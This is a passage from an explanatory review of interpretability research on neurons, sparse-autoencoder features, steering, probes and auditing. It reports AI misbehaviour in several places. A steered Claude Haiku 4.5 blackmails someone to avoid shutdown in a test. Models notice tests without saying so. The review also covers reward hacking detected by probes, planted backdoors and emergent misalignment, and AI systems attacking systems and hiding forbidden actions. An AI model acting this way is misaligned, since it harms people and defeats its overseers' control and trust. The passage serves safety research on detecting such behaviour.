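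The number of these six neurons that the model needs depends on the question. The table shows the average divergence on 100 prompts when the researchers kept different members of the community and removed the other neurons in those layers.

| Members kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| The layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | about 0.2 |
| The layer-14 neuron only | 0.68 |
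| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Two neurons are enough to produce almost the whole effect, but removing them from the full community does only moderate damage because the other neurons partly replace them. The smallest set of neurons that can produce an effect may therefore be much smaller than the set a researcher must remove to stop it. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

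At least one community passed the tests on 10.3 percent of the new prompts, meaning that a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. A single community covered four or more layers on 8.7 percent of prompts, and twelve or more on 3.3 percent. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so most of these communities only partly explain a prediction.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities without changing the number in each layer. In a smaller version of the experiment, with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent of prompts and the real ones 9.9 percent. The real communities therefore contain information about which neurons work together. But the baseline is high enough that a few of the successes could come from single neurons that are important in any community.

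In the same experiment, communities built from activation strength alone, without the slope, covered only 2.5 to 2.7 percent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities. Activation strength therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a neuron matters for a particular prediction. Because inneratom-ai ranks neurons by strength, its counts may include many that a better ranking would leave out.

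Not all of the remaining 90 percent of prompts are evidence against neurons. The search covers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups of neurons that work at different positions. At any one level of detail, it also assigns each neuron to a single community, even if the neuron takes part in several. And if no single set of layers affects a prediction enough to pass the tests, no community can explain it. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3 percent as an upper limit.

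### Small circuits that are still hard to understand

A small circuit narrows the search for an explanation, but someone still has to work out what its parts do together, and the connections can greatly outnumber the neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for agreement and measured how strongly each one affected the others. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent, which is too many for anyone to follow by hand. They say that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too numerous for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping similar ones automatically.

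The important neurons also change from one prediction to the next. If a model uses 300 neurons for one token and a different 300 for the next, describing the first set doesn't help explain the second. Explaining the whole model would therefore require describing nearly all its neurons, even if each prediction uses only a few. Communities reduce this problem when the same group recurs across predictions, as the addition neurons do in questions about months and hours.

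A good score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. Redundant neurons can give several small, equally faithful circuits, and a ranking method may find one of them for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. Measuring completeness can reveal this, as can selecting a second circuit using different sentences or a different attribution method. If the two circuits shared few neurons, an explanation of what the individual neurons in either one do would be less convincing.

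The labels are often less certain than the counts. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the communities by comparing predictions before and after ablation, and they warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. For example, ablation can show clearly that a community lowers the probability of the word "fraction", but it doesn't explain why this takes several neurons.

### From grammar to harder tasks

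Agreement is well suited to small circuits because the answer is one of two forms of the same verb, the rule is simple, and the situation occurs constantly in training. Shilov and colleagues suggest that dedicating a few neurons to frequent tasks that require a precise answer may benefit a model by reducing interference from other functions. They did not test this idea, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

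The communities fit this pattern. Of those classified, 42.3 percent complete common phrases, 19.5 percent suppress particular words, and 3.7 percent handle retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and factual recall. Only 2.9 percent handle grammar, but they account for 15.3 percent of the prompts that the classified communities explained, because a few grammatical groups are useful in many sentences.

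Negation appears to involve more neurons than agreement. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scored 353,280 neurons on how much they contribute to changing an answer when a sentence contains a negation. The top 1 percent, or 3,533 neurons, accounted for 39.7 percent of the positive attribution, and the top 10 percent accounted for 75.5 percent. The attribution is concentrated, but a circuit of 200 neurons would still leave out most of the effect. Some of the important neurons also differed between kinds of fact.

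A smaller set of neurons could still influence the prediction. After removing the negation signal from Gemma 3 4B, the researchers restored 256 selected neurons to their usual values for the negated sentence. This shifted the prediction by 22.0 percent on a normalised scale, compared with −0.3 percent for a matching set of random neurons. Restoring attention heads as well raised the shift to 36.5 percent, so the combined set accounts for only part of the change.

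The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports a similar limit from steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Changing a few influential neurons could reliably alter the model's behaviour, but the effect levelled off as the changes grew. One reason is that normalisation rescales the residual stream after each addition. A researcher therefore can't assume that making larger changes to a small circuit will make up for the neurons it leaves out.

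*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares small sets of neurons across a wider range of abilities. For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the most important 0.1 percent of neurons with those from a different input, then measured performance on other tasks. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 32.0 percent for formal reasoning (which includes arithmetic, logic and code), 16.0 percent for physical reasoning and 7.9 percent for social reasoning.

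The damage was also fairly specific. Replacing the neurons for physical reasoning reduced accuracy in that domain 3.9 times as much as in others, and the model still wrote well-formed sentences while reaching wrong conclusions. Replacing the neurons for language introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning. Small sets of neurons can thus matter to abilities much more complex than choosing a verb. But social reasoning kept most of its accuracy when its top 0.1 percent of neurons were replaced, so either many more neurons contribute to it or the remaining ones can compensate.

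## Detecting and changing behaviour with neurons and features

Detecting or changing a model's behaviour doesn't require a complete circuit for it. Simpler methods include giving the model an instruction, fine-tuning it, or training a classifier on its activations, and each usually takes less work than interpreting neurons or training a dictionary of features. Neurons and features are worth using only if they work better than these methods, or if the simpler methods aren't available, for example because there are no labelled examples.

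### Adding a vector and clamping a unit

The simplest way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector v to the residual stream at every token:

new x = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference of means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

A researcher can also clamp a unit, which means holding its activation at a chosen value. To clamp an SAE feature, they compute the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, change the feature's activation, decode the result, and add the missing part back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this procedure. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the changed feature cancels out, which leaves

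new x = x + (α − f)d

where f is the feature's normal activation and d is its direction. If f is 3 and α is 30, clamping adds 27d. If f is already 30, clamping changes nothing.

Clamping a neuron has the same effect on the stream, with the neuron's activation in place of f and its output vector in place of d. A researcher can also add the output vector directly at every token. This bypasses the neuron's gate, so the model receives the vector even in contexts where the neuron would be inactive.

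In the best-known demonstration of clamping, Templeton and colleagues used a feature from their largest dictionary that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. They also found that clamping features for deception, sycophancy and bias changed the model's output. However, they warn that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie, so a deception feature is not in itself a sign of danger.

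The bridge experiment shows that the feature influences what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues didn't compare clamping the feature with asking Claude to talk about the bridge, so the experiment doesn't show that clamping is a good way to control a model.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for 500 concepts in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The concepts came from automated descriptions of SAE features, so each had a matching feature.

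In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it to bring in the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the answer scores 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent text that ignores the concept or for repeating the concept in gibberish.

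In the detection task, each method assigns each text a number that should be higher when the concept is present. A method's score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher number than a text without it. The table shows scores averaged over two layers of each model.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
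| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute and trains small additions to the weight matrices. It steered much better than any SAE feature, and prompting steered better than LoRA. Even the difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute, beat SAE features on both tasks.

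The linear probe is among the best methods for detection and the worst in the table for steering. A probe learns whatever direction separates the examples, but the model may make little use of that direction. Antverg and Belinkov similarly found that the neurons that are best for reading a property are not necessarily those that affect the output.

Choosing SAE features by using labelled examples instead of automated descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This means that many of the descriptions belonged to features that detect the described concept poorly, and that the dictionary often contained a feature that detects it better. However, the features chosen with labelled examples were no more effective for steering.

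Prompting has an advantage over steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions, which is all that most everyday uses require. Steering may still help where an instruction wouldn't, such as when a researcher wants to know how a model behaves if it no longer represents a particular concept.

### Choosing features for their effects

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do because it relied on poor labels. They labelled features with data from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well a cut-off on that fraction predicted each tag.

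They scored the match with a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag found on 1 percent of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They then discarded rare tags and any features that scored poorly on an existing test of steering, and kept the 50 best feature–tag pairs.

The selected features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 much better than Wu and colleagues had reported. On several forums the features matched AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher. The result also held in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune their method. They report that a random sample of 100 features with the usual automated labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so more lenient scoring doesn't explain the improvement.

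However, the two studies measure different things. AxBench tests how well each method can steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the dictionary and keep the concepts that it represents best. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, from 20 values between 100 and 575. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but the dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept a user needs.

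Surprisingly, most of the gain came from matching features to tags, and the test of steering ability made only a modest difference. In AxBench, by contrast, labelled examples had not improved steering. One possible reason for the difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen could discard every concept without a close match.

They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it a poor choice for a product. They find it more useful for checking labels. If clamping a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label reflects more than a coincidence in the texts used to find it.

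A feature's downstream connections can also help predict whether it will steer the model. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in another note in *Circuits Updates*, describe two transcoder features that both respond to "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

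They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
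| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the top passages, Opus did barely better than chance. The groups were deliberately hard, so this result overstates the problem for typical features. Information about downstream features helped more than the list of promoted words did.

The same method found one feature, among several related to desperation, that could change Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour in a test scenario. Haiku normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to blackmail anyone. Strengthening this feature made it blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, while strengthening the others had no effect. This feature's connections led to features about acting on desperation, whereas the others' connections led to features about discussing it.

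### Probes on features and probes on activations

For detection, the main alternative to SAE features is a linear probe on the raw activation vector x. A probe on SAE features has the same form but takes the feature activations f as input. The SAE computes f from x, so f can't contain any information that x lacks. The features could still make that information easier to find, particularly when there are few labelled examples or some labels are wrong.

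In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve its performance. Arora and colleagues cite the study as evidence that supervised methods often beat sparse dictionaries.

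This is a fairer test than a single contest, because a new method can be useful without being the best on average, as long as it does better than existing methods in cases that a user can recognise in advance. The SAE probes also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers later got similar results with simple baselines.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached much the same conclusion in its 2025 report of negative results. The team trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of requests missing from the training data. Probes on SAE features did worse than linear probes on the activations. Training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs as a result.

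Companies that need a monitor have also tended to choose probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes use a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour to detect it in real time. Goodfire used trained probes even though its researchers have made some of the strongest claims for readable neurons.

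### Neurons as detectors without labels

The argument about information also applies to neurons. A gated neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, so a probe on the stream can use any information the neuron detects. But the neuron already exists, so nobody has to train it, and if it has an accurate description, nobody has to collect examples.

Shone and Dunlap tested this idea in the second part of their November 2026 study, using open-weight models. To find neurons for a topic, they used three kinds of information:

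- the passages that activate each neuron most strongly;
- an automated description of those passages;
- the words that the J-lens associates with the neuron's output vector.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search used this information to choose neurons, whose activations then served as the detector. Combining evidence about inputs and outputs helps find neurons like the "John" neuron from Shone and Dunlap's first part, which a search of descriptions alone would miss.

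The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This would be expected if the model has learned useful distinctions that keywords miss, but no small group of neurons captures the exact boundary that a labelled dataset defines. For instance, a news report about a crime and a request for help committing one may share most of their keywords, yet a policy may treat them very differently.

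A classifier is therefore the better choice when good labels exist. The case for neurons is strongest when a new concern arises and there are no labelled data. Even then, it is possible to train a classifier on examples written by a language model, as AxBench did. These examples may not resemble real misuse, and the classifier could learn the quirks of the model that wrote them. Comparing neurons with classifiers trained on synthetic examples, using real harmful requests as the test, would show how much neurons add.

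Monitoring neurons also takes little extra computation, because the model computes their activations anyway, while asking a second language model to judge each text requires a separate run. The operator still has to decide how strong an activation should raise an alarm. Without labels, they could set the threshold according to how many alarms people can review. A service with a million messages a day that flags the top 0.1 percent would have 1,000 to read, but the operator wouldn't know how many harmful messages fell below the threshold.

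### Neuron output vectors for steering

Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained steering methods. If a neuron promotes a concept in the few contexts that activate it, adding its output vector can promote the same concept elsewhere. This supports their claim that the output vectors have a fairly stable meaning.

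This result is better than AxBench's for SAE features, which did worse than most trained methods. Part of the reason may be that Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using J-lens readouts, which estimate a vector's effect on the output, while AxBench chose SAE features by descriptions of what activates them. Experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen and by Goel and colleagues suggest that features also steer better when researchers choose them carefully, so the gap between neurons and features could come from the selection method rather than the units.

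In AxBench, prompting beat every trained steering method on average. Steering with a neuron's output vector could therefore work as well as steering with a trained vector and still be less effective than prompting.

### Finding hidden behaviours after fine-tuning

Neurons have a more distinctive advantage when an auditor is checking what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights but keeps its architecture, so the auditor can compare each neuron directly with the one at the same position in the original model. SAEs trained separately on each model would give two different dictionaries, and some of the differences would come from SAE training instead of fine-tuning.

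Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They used three types of "model organism", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known problem. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the text. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the text seems unrelated to that trait.

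Researchers looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is valuable because testing a model's answers can miss a backdoor. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, an auditor could ask thousands of questions without using it, but the changes to the weights are there whether or not the trigger appears.

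The study also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A description written for a neuron in the base model may therefore still apply after fine-tuning. An auditor could read the existing descriptions of the neurons that changed most, instead of describing several hundred thousand neurons again.

However, model organisms are an easier test than commercial assistants. Their training is usually narrow, so the planted behaviour accounts for much of the difference between the two models. Turning a base model into an assistant changes its manners, knowledge, refusals and reasoning all at once, so the neurons behind a hidden behaviour could be a small fraction of those that changed. An outside auditor may also not have the earlier model.

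### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous information, a process called unlearning. They commonly measure success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. With four choices per question, a model that has forgotten everything should get about 25 percent right. But a model that still has the knowledge could also score 25 percent if something prevents it from using that knowledge.

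If unlearning only hides knowledge, anyone with the model's weights could recover it. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that other researchers had modified with unlearning methods aimed at WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They compared the neurons before and after unlearning to see how each family of methods lowered the score and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

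The methods whose effects carried over to new material appeared to work somewhat like a backdoor, in which a trigger switches on a behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Here the trigger would be the hazardous topic, and the behaviour would be a failure to answer. A small added mechanism like this could lower the score on every question about the topic while leaving the stored facts untouched. Hase and colleagues suggested something similar about fact editing, where a change in one layer can override information from others.

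If reversing the changes to some neurons restores the right answers, the model must still have had the facts. If it doesn't, the facts may be gone, or the researchers may have missed the neurons that block them. The claim that most methods hide knowledge is therefore better supported than any claim that a particular method has removed it. But it covers only cybersecurity, and methods that fail there might do better on other subjects.

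SAE features have not made it easy to remove knowledge from a model. In two small Gemma models, setting biology-related features to zero did not make the models worse at WMDP's biology questions. Scaling the features to negative values did, and doing this to a single feature could suppress some correct answers with few side effects. Doing it to several features at once affected answers on more topics, but harmed the models' other abilities at least as much as an existing unlearning method did.

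### Neurons chosen for one behaviour

Researchers can also start with a behaviour and search for the neurons most associated with it. *H-Neurons* (2025) did this for hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. It found that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate.

To test whether these neurons affect behaviour, the researchers scaled their activations. Amplifying them made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading context, give sycophantic answers and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote compliance with the user in general, even when this makes the answers less accurate.

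Neurons selected to detect hallucination also affected at least three other behaviours, partly because of the selection method. A model that invents an answer is often going along with a question it should have challenged, so a search for neurons active during hallucination will also find neurons for going along with the user. The name "hallucination neurons" comes from how the researchers found them and may not describe what they do. Anyone who turned them down to reduce errors would need to check whether the model had also become less willing to follow reasonable instructions.

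The same classifier worked on base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining. This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) questions part of the evidence from *H-Neurons*, which showed that a classifier trained on one dataset can detect hallucinations in another, but did not measure whether training on each dataset selects the same neurons. A classifier could transfer even if the selected neurons didn't overlap. Suppose 20 neurons become active when a model guesses. Training on one dataset might select the first ten, and training on another the last ten, yet each classifier would work on both. Low overlap would therefore be evidence against one small, identifiable set of neurons, but it wouldn't rule out a common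 mechanism with many redundant parts.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models' activations to find the neurons most responsible for refusing harmful requests, and selected about 5 percent of all neurons. Patching only these neurons' activations restored more than 90 percent of the safety performance. Researchers could also use these activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be harmful.

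Many of the neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness, while the neurons for reasoning were mostly different. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations that helpfulness training produces, the model became less safe, and when they used the activations from safety training, it became less helpful. The researchers suggest that making a model safer can make it less useful because the two goals need different activations from the same neurons.

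In a model with as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B, five percent is about 23,000 neurons, and two groups of that size chosen at random would share more than 1,100. The safety and helpfulness groups overlapped by much more than this, but in groups this large, an individual neuron may have little to do with either. The result shows where an intervention works, but not what most of those neurons contribute.

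### From units to written explanations

Potts, who also worked on AxBench, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Potts added that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely first on large teams of people and AIs trying to provoke bad behaviour.

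Research groups have since moved towards practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now chooses problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), saying it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

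One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing at the time, and it takes them a long time to work that out from a list of active neurons or features.

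Anthropic has also developed tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model together. The first copy receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards both copies for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. An SAE also reconstructs activations, but it uses a list of features instead of text.

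In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those with baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

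The method's weakness is that training rewards descriptions for helping to reconstruct the vector, whether or not they are true. A description could include a false detail that helps the second copy rebuild the vector or has no effect on the result. Readers are also less likely to suspect such errors in fluent text than in a garbled list of words.

The change removes much of the original purpose of learned features. Researchers wanted a dictionary that would turn any activation into a readable list, and a translator can do this without anyone labelling millions of features. Features remain useful for finding patterns nobody has thought to ask about, and for tracing how one part of a computation leads to another.

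The case for using neurons has never depended on their being a complete dictionary of the residual stream, so it is weakened less. A written description of an activation doesn't identify the weights that produced it, so an auditor still needs to look at parts of the network to learn what fine-tuning changed or whether unlearning left the facts in place. Neurons are parts that exist in every version of the network.

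Methods that explain residual stream directions in words could also make neurons easier to read, because a neuron's output vector is such a direction. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compared several of these methods on difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench and trained steering vectors for 119 behaviours. Natural language autoencoders and a new method that generates example texts for a direction performed about equally well. Both did significantly better than the J-lens or searching a corpus for matching passages.

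Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons using the J-lens and top passages. Better explanations of output vectors might therefore improve their detectors and their steering. A researcher could check each new explanation by changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the output.
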